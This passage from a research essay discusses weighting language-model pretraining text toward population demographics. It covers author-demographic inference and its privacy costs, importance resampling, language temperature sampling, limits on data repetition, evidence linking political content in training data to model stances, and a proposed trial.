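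Wang and colleagues tested something more basic: whether they could work out how many people live in a European region from its Twitter users. As in ordinary survey sampling, they weighted each user by the inverse of the chance of being included. With $M_g$ users in a group and a probability $\pi_g$ of being on the platform, the estimated population is

$$\hat N = \sum_g \frac{M_g}{\pi_g}$$

They estimated these probabilities by comparing 3.2 million users' inferred ages and genders with census counts. Without demographics, the average error for a region left out of the calculation was 88%. Using age and gender reduced it to 54%, and a version that also used census counts for each combination of age and gender reduced it to 33%, though part of that gain may come from working with logarithms. When they left out a whole country, this last version's error rose to 81%. A developer therefore can't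 safely estimate how likely people in one country are to publish and apply the figures to another country.

The most impressive result is in *PoSSUM*, whose method of pooling neighbouring groups appeared earlier. In October 2024, a language model read the posts of 1,054 users of X, formerly Twitter, and guessed their demographics, past vote and current preference. After multilevel regression and post-stratification, the poll picked the right winner in 50 of the 51 contests in the US presidential election. Assuming that every contest would go as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right, and the poll adjusted for 2020 votes, so past results probably account for much of its accuracy. Web text has no trait comparable to past vote for which population totals are known.

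### Organisations, machines and the dead

About three-quarters of the sites in *AboutMe* belong to organisations, which have no age or education to weight on. The developer could try to identify the employee who wrote each page, but that person may have been expressing the organisation's views in its house style.

Removing organisations from the count of people is sensible, but the benefit may be small. When Wang and colleagues did so, most of their population estimates improved slightly, but not significantly in the statistical sense. But organisations clustered in large cities, where counting them as people could cause substantial errors.

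Machine-written text has no human author, but a classifier may still assign it to a group. If a third of the text with a group's label came from machines, doubling the group's weight would also double the weight of that machine-written text. Developers should therefore look for machine-written text before estimating each group's share.

Dead authors belonged to a past population rather than the current one. Apertus's training data included books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old works. Counting a Victorian novelist as a British man would reduce the weight of living British men, although the novelist's views and language may have little in common with theirs.

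The developer could give organisations, machines and dead authors their own mixture proportions and apply survey weights only to living individuals. This limits how much the weights can change the corpus. If living individuals wrote 25% of the corpus and a group wrote 10% of that part, doubling the group's share of that part raises its share of the whole corpus from 2.5% to 5%.

### The privacy cost of profiling authors

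To weight individual authors, the developer would have to build a database of millions of people's probable race, religion or politics without asking them. This is getting easier. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models given only a username inferred demographics with moderate to high accuracy. Such a database could expose traits that people had chosen not to reveal and attach false identities to people it mislabeled.

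As a precaution, Lucy and colleagues mostly extracted what people had stated about themselves instead of guessing, and Giorgi and colleagues released only county-level data, not their estimates for individuals. A developer could likewise estimate the mix of authors from a small random sample of documents, then delete the individual labels. That would be enough to measure an imbalance, but weighting each document would still require labeling every one.

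Surveying authors directly may be a better way to find out who wrote the text. The developer could draw documents at random, contact their authors and ask them to complete a short survey. With 1,000 independent replies, the margin of error for a group that makes up 10% of authors would be about 2 percentage points. Anonymous writers would be hard to reach and others would ignore the invitation, so the developer would still have to account for selection bias. But the answers would come from the authors themselves, who could also say whether they want a model to learn from their writing.

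## Reweighting web text and measuring the effects

Developers rarely know who wrote a web page, but they give some pages far more weight than others. They decide how many tokens come from each source and language, and they use quality scores to keep or discard documents. As Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Repetition Mismatch*, a common way to choose a mixture is to train on several at small scale, see which performs best, and extrapolate to the full run. This method is meant to improve the model's score and, unlike survey weighting, does not use population totals.

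*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a special focus on Russian, whose developers used all three kinds of weight. They scored documents for quality and later raised the share of English text from about 37% to about 70%, while cutting the share from mC4, a large web corpus, from 64% to 16%. Such decisions also reflect a view about whose writing is worth learning from. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives the definition of "quality" as an example of how developers' values enter a model.

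### Resampling towards a target corpus

Importance resampling is the closest of these methods to survey weighting. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, start with a large raw corpus and a small target corpus, such as Wikipedia and books. They then select raw documents that together resemble the target. Their method, DSIR, has three steps:

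1. Count how often words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in each corpus. To save memory, DSIR sorts them into 10,000 buckets and counts the buckets.
2. For each raw document, estimate how probable its counts $z$ would be in the target corpus and in the raw corpus, and divide the first probability by the second:

$$w = \frac{\hat p_{\text{target}}(z)}{\hat q_{\text{raw}}(z)}$$

3. Draw documents at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and never draw the same one twice.

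The weight has the same form as $P_g/p_g$, the population share divided by the pool share. But a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences multiply. If each of 100 words is 1.1 times as common in the target, the document's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000. A survey estimate with such weights would depend on a handful of people. DSIR limits this effect by using each document at most once, so it also can't give a group more text than the group wrote.

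The filter used for GPT-3 doesn't aim to match the target exactly. A classifier scores each document's resemblance to the target with a number $f$ between 0 and 1, and the filter keeps the document if $f$ exceeds a random threshold. With the usual settings, it keeps about 42% of documents that score 0.9 and about 3% of those that score 0.5, a ratio of 16. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, weights proportional to $f/(1-f)$ would match the target, and the ratio would be 9.

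Xie and colleagues tested the methods by giving RoBERTa further training on selected text and then fine-tuning it on eight classification tasks. The average F1 score was 83.8 with DSIR, 82.9 with the GPT-3 style of filter and 82.6 with random text. Taking the documents with the highest classifier scores did almost as well as DSIR (83.7). The choice of target mattered more, since selecting text for the least suitable of the eight tasks lowered F1 by 6% on average, and by 30% on a test of recognising partisan news.

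Survey weighting would need a target corpus that represents a population, which Wikipedia and books don't. A developer could ask a probability sample of adults to contribute some of their writing and use that as the target. The weights would then favour web pages with similar vocabulary, whoever wrote them. Two people who disagree about immigration use many of the same words, so matching word counts could leave the balance of opinions almost unchanged. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) adds neural network features to capture more of a document's overall context, but these features still describe the text and not its author.

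### Temperature sampling of languages

For languages, developers often use temperature sampling. If language $l$ supplies a share $p_l$ of the available text, its share of training becomes

$$q_l = \frac{p_l^{1/t}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/t}}$$

where $t$ is the temperature. At $t = 1$, the shares don't change. Higher temperatures bring them closer together. If one language has 100 times as much text as another, it gets 25 times as much training at $t = 1.43$ and 4 times as much at $t = 3.33$.

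Temperature sampling uses a formula like the one for language demand discussed earlier, but it raises the amount of text to a power instead of the number of speakers. If two languages have equal amounts of text, but one has 100 million speakers and the other 1 million, temperature sampling gives them equal shares at every temperature. Survey weights based on the number of speakers would give the first language 100 times the share of the second.

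Developers also choose the temperature for reasons unrelated to population. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a corpus for a model covering eleven languages used in Southeast Asia. English would have made up 94.3% of the text, but the researchers set the temperature to 1.21, which reduced it to 89.7%, to match its share in the training data of Meta's Llama 2.

### What small languages gained and large ones lost

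The Gamayun team compared sampling methods by training models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They also tried UniMax, which limits how many times a small language's text can be repeated and divides the remaining training equally among the larger languages. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better.

| Language | Proportional to text | Temperature 1.43 | Temperature 3.33 | UniMax, up to 6 repeats |
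|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 | 6.14 |
| French | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 | 7.05 |
| German | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 | 8.72 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 6.15 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| A low-resource language | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 | 3.87 |

The milder temperature cut perplexity by 8% for the low-resource language and raised it by 1% for English. The higher temperature cut the low-resource language's perplexity by 17% but raised English perplexity by 14%. UniMax worsened results for the large languages and barely improved them for the smaller ones. The team kept proportional sampling because its main priorities were English and Russian.

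The best temperature in the table depends on how the languages are weighted. If the seven languages count equally, the average loss is lowest at a temperature of 1.43, and even 3.33 is slightly better than proportional sampling. If they count in proportion to their text, English dominates the average and proportional sampling looks best.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of a language's share of the training data from the effect of its amount of text. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, even 60% English did not hurt the other languages. The smaller languages were therefore harmed by losing text rather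 than by having a small share.

Foroutan and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, always with 40 billion tokens of English. Sampling the other languages in proportion to their text gave English test scores of 49% to 50%, while temperature sampling, with a temperature of 3.3, gave 42% to 44%. They suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which temperature sampling reduces. That can't easily explain the result for 25 languages, where the scores differed by 7 points but the English loss was practically the same (2.678 and 2.675). With 400 languages, the loss was also higher under temperature sampling, at 2.707 compared with 2.678. They attribute the general problem to noisy text in very small languages.

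A larger model can reduce the conflict. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied models with layers that contain several sub-networks, called experts, and use only one for each token. With the amount of training text per language held constant, going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in one with 32 experts, an 83% smaller increase. In repeat runs at one model size, the increase was 66% to 84% smaller.

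When they expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages, using 1.92 times the original computation restored the average loss on the first 50, but 32 of those languages still had higher loss than before. Another model restored the loss on all 50 with 2.32 times the original computation. A developer who reweights text should therefore report the result for each group, because the average can stay the same while most groups get worse.

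### A group with 1% of the text and 10% of the population

Small languages are one case of a general problem. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but wrote 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, or 100 billion tokens. The survey formula gives the group's text a weight of 0.10/0.01, or 10, and all other text a weight of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. To apply these weights, the developer can repeat the group's text, discard other text, or do both.

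| Plan | Tokens from the group | All training tokens | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over everything | 0.1 trillion | 10 trillion | 1% |
| Ten passes over the group's text | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 10% |
| One pass, with other text cut | 0.1 trillion | 1 trillion | 10% |
| Four passes, same total | 0.4 trillion | 10 trillion | 4% |
| Four passes, with other text cut | 0.4 trillion | 4 trillion | 10% |

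Discarding nine-tenths of the corpus would be wasteful. If the developer is limited to four passes, it must either stop at a share of about 4% or train on 4 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

Multiplying the loss on the group's text by 10 avoids literal repetition, but it gives the same 100 billion tokens ten times the influence, which risks the unstable training described earlier. If tokens were independent survey answers, Kish's formula would put the effective size of the weighted corpus at 5.5 trillion, compared with 1 trillion after the cut. This favours weighting over discarding, provided that the model can learn from the group's text many times without memorising it.

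### How many passes a model can tolerate

The four-pass limit comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass over 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as $U$ tokens with $R$ extra passes:

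$$D' = U + 15\,U\left(1 - e^{-R/15}\right)$$

By this formula, four passes over the group's text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and ten passes are equivalent to one pass over 7.8 times as much, so ten passes would still look worthwhile.

This is now an optimistic estimate, because the formula assumes that repetition can never make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it can, and that each extra pass did more damage than the one before. Larger models suffered more. They proposed adding a penalty to the usual prediction of the loss, and its simplest form is

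$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ a constant fitted to the data. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, cut $P$ by about 70%. By this formula, that allows about 3.3 times as many extra passes for the same penalty, though strong weight decay only pays off above a certain amount of computation.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text. A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. On a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model.

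These results mainly concern repeating a whole corpus, whereas weighting repeats one group's text among fresh text from everyone else. The fresh text seems to help. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds, across more than 2,000 training runs, that models could reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times when the rest of the mixture was plentiful. The best number of repetitions depended on the model's size, the amount of scarce text and the available compute.

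Ten passes over 100 billion tokens therefore look feasible, but neither four nor 20 passes should serve as a universal limit. A group with only 100 million tokens would be much harder for a large model. Chai and Xiong found that repeating sections of the corpus back to back, instead of spreading the repeats across training, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer documents also raised it. So it is better to repeat all of a group's text ten times than a tenth of it a hundred times.

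### Why small trials make repetition look harmless

Zhou and colleagues show that testing such weights on a small scale first, as a developer naturally would, can be badly misleading. They mixed FineWeb, a web corpus too large to need repeating, with WikiText, a dataset of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles. For each of five models, with between 30 million and 1.17 billion parameters, they looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. In separate runs, they used 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed instead.

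For the largest model and the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes over it. In a trial with one-sixteenth of the tokens, the best share differed by 85 percentage points, so it must have been 100% WikiText. Training on WikiText alone meant only two passes over it in the trial but would have meant 32 in the full run.

Their remedy was to shrink the scarce dataset along with the trial. If the trial uses one-sixteenth of the training tokens and one-sixteenth of WikiText, any given mixture repeats WikiText as often as it would in the full run. The table shows how far the share predicted from the shortest trial alone was from the best share.

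| Model size | WikiText, ordinary trial | WikiText, repeats matched | PubMed, ordinary trial | PubMed, repeats matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 points | 55 points | 30 points | 50 points |
| 124 million | 65 points | 20 points | 65 points | 20 points |
| 345 million | 75 points | 10 points | 75 points | 10 points |
| 757 million | 75 points | 5 points | 65 points | 10 points |
| 1.17 billion | 85 points | 10 points | 70 points | 15 points |

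Matching made the predictions worse for the smallest model. Its best mixture repeated WikiText about 24 times, and the shrunken dataset gave it too little unique text to learn from. A developer can also skip matching by running trials of several lengths and extrapolating the trend. For the largest model, extrapolating from two lengths reduced the WikiText error to 9 points and using four reduced it to about 1 point, but those four trials used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

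In the example with 10 trillion tokens, an ordinary trial with 100 billion training tokens would draw only 10 billion from the group to reach a 10% share, so it would repeat nothing and couldn't reveal any harm from repetition. To get ten passes, the developer would have to limit the trial to 1 billion of the group's 100 billion tokens.

Zhou and colleagues ran most configurations once, used only English text, and chose the mixture that was best for the scarce source. A mixture that is best for one group's text may not be best for everyone. Their evidence still rules out using ordinary small trials to check whether large weights are safe.

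### Political content and model stances

Loss and test scores don't show whether reweighted text changes a model's values. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the politics of training data with those of the resulting models. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is open. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

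On average, about 5% of pretraining documents and 2% of post-training documents had a political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining datasets, and was 4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1 in the two post-training datasets. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning news articles in a test. These counts don't measure how many people of each leaning wrote the documents.

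Ceron and colleagues then measured the balance of support and opposition in the documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They measured the models' stances on the same issues with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its data averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its main pretraining data, which suggests the pattern existed before post-training. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave many invalid answers.

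Even a correlation this high is limited evidence that the data shaped the models, because each figure is based on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also had similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. If one dataset has a correlation of 0.92 with a model and 0.96 with a second dataset, the second must have a correlation of at least 0.77 with the model, even if the model wasn't trained on it. The comparison therefore can't show that a model's own data made the difference. Ceron and colleagues say that the link is associative and that changing the data might not change the models' stances in proportion.

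Settling that requires training the same model on datasets that differ only in a group's share. The multilingual experiments did this for languages. Foroutan and colleagues varied English from 0% to 100% of the text, but they measured loss and test scores, not opinions. In the earlier experiment with Democrats' and Republicans' answers, changing the post-training mixture did change models' opinions. Ceron and colleagues also cite studies in which training models towards particular political opinions moved the models slightly. These results make it plausible that pretraining shares affect opinions too, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

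It is also unclear whether any developer has raked a pretraining corpus to population totals, because developers' public accounts of their data rarely describe the writers. DSIR takes its target from another corpus, and temperature sampling and UniMax start from the amount of text available, so none of them rakes to population totals.

### New text, gentler filters and later tuning

More text from the group would be better than more passes over the same text. Supplying 10% of 10 trillion tokens in four passes would take 250 billion tokens from the group in the example, so the developer must find another 150 billion. Commissioning them is hardly realistic, since a million people would each have to write 150,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Licensing archives or digitising books and newspapers could supply more, though the people who wrote old newspapers may not resemble the group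 today.

Some of the missing text may already be in the raw web data. In the earlier illustration, 35% of one group's text passed the quality filter. If the same rate applied to this group, dropping the filter for its text would increase the supply from 100 billion to about 286 billion tokens, enough for a 10% share in 3.5 passes. Dropping the filter for everyone would raise the group's share only a little, because the supply of everyone else's text would grow too.

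The value of the rescued text depends on why the filter rejected it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering mainly helps with noisy datasets, which suggests that developers can relax it on cleaner datasets with little harm. But the Gamayun team found that adding more Chinese text from mC4 eventually did almost nothing for Chinese and still made English worse, which they blamed on the text's low quality. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, reports that in the last stage of pretraining, adding more high-quality text with language shares unchanged gave better results than repeating text from small languages. A developer should therefore have members of the group check a sample of the rejected documents before relaxing the filter.

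Reviewing and reweighting data is most practical at the later tuning stage, where the datasets are much smaller. OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data take up 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for its main pretraining data. The same post-training experiment showed that fine-tuning can also correct a model's political leaning.

Tuning is less suitable for teaching a model a dialect or the history of a region. The Gamayun report cites evidence that new information in post-training can make a model more likely to invent facts. Repetition is also a problem in tuning. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that too many repeats of a target domain raise the loss in both fine-tuning and pretraining, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports the same for heavy repetition of a small specialist corpus during pretraining.

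The best option therefore depends on the aim. To change the balance of opinions in a model's answers, tuning on representative answers seems the obvious first step. If the model writes a group's language badly or has learned little about its members' lives, the developer needs more of their text, and should look for new or wrongly rejected documents before repeating those already in the training data.

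### A trial of values and ability

A small experiment could show whether applying population weights to pretraining text changes a model's values, and how much it reduces the model's abilities. Each run would train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, 1/500 of the 10 trillion in the example. The group's text would shrink by the same factor, from 100 billion tokens to 200 million, so the number of passes over it would stay the same.

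Using the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the planned full run, here 20 to 1, adds some protection. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that if a small model tolerates a certain number of repeats, a larger model with the same ratio probably will too.

| Run | Group's share of training | Group's unique text | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1% | 200 million tokens | None |
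| Partial weights | 4% | 200 million tokens | Group's text, 4 passes |
| Full weights | 10% | 200 million tokens | Group's text, 10 passes |
| Fresh text | 10% | 2 billion tokens | None |
| Random repeats | 1% | 200 million tokens | 200 million tokens by other people, 10 passes |

The fresh-text run shows the effect of a larger share without repetition, and comparing it with the full-weights run shows how much repetition hurts results for the group. The random-repeats run shows how much repetition harms the model regardless of whose text is repeated. This design requires a group with at least 2 billion tokens, so the researchers would choose one with plenty of text and withhold most of it from the other runs.

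Researchers should identify the group from what writers say about themselves, not from their writing style, so that the trial doesn't test a stereotype. There should also be a recent probability survey in which the group and the rest of the target population gave different answers to the same opinion questions.

After pretraining, the researchers would give every model the same short fine-tuning on instructions that contain no opinions, because base models answer survey questions erratically. They would then ask each model several hundred of the survey's questions in varied wordings. For each question, they would compare the probability the model gives each answer with the share of the population that gave that answer.

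To measure ability, they would use general tests and the loss on new text by authors absent from the training data, with separate results for the group and for everyone else. Before training, they should decide how large a drop in ability they would accept for either. Three runs of each kind, with different random seeds, would show how much the results vary by chance. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, all 15 runs together would need about as much computation as training one of Foroutan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models.

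If the fresh-text models' opinions move towards the population's but the full-weights models' don't, the developer needs more text rather than larger weights. If neither moves, reweighting by author is probably a poor way to change a model's values, and only better performance for the group could justify it. The opinions could also move away from the population's if the group's members who publish online hold different views from those who don't.
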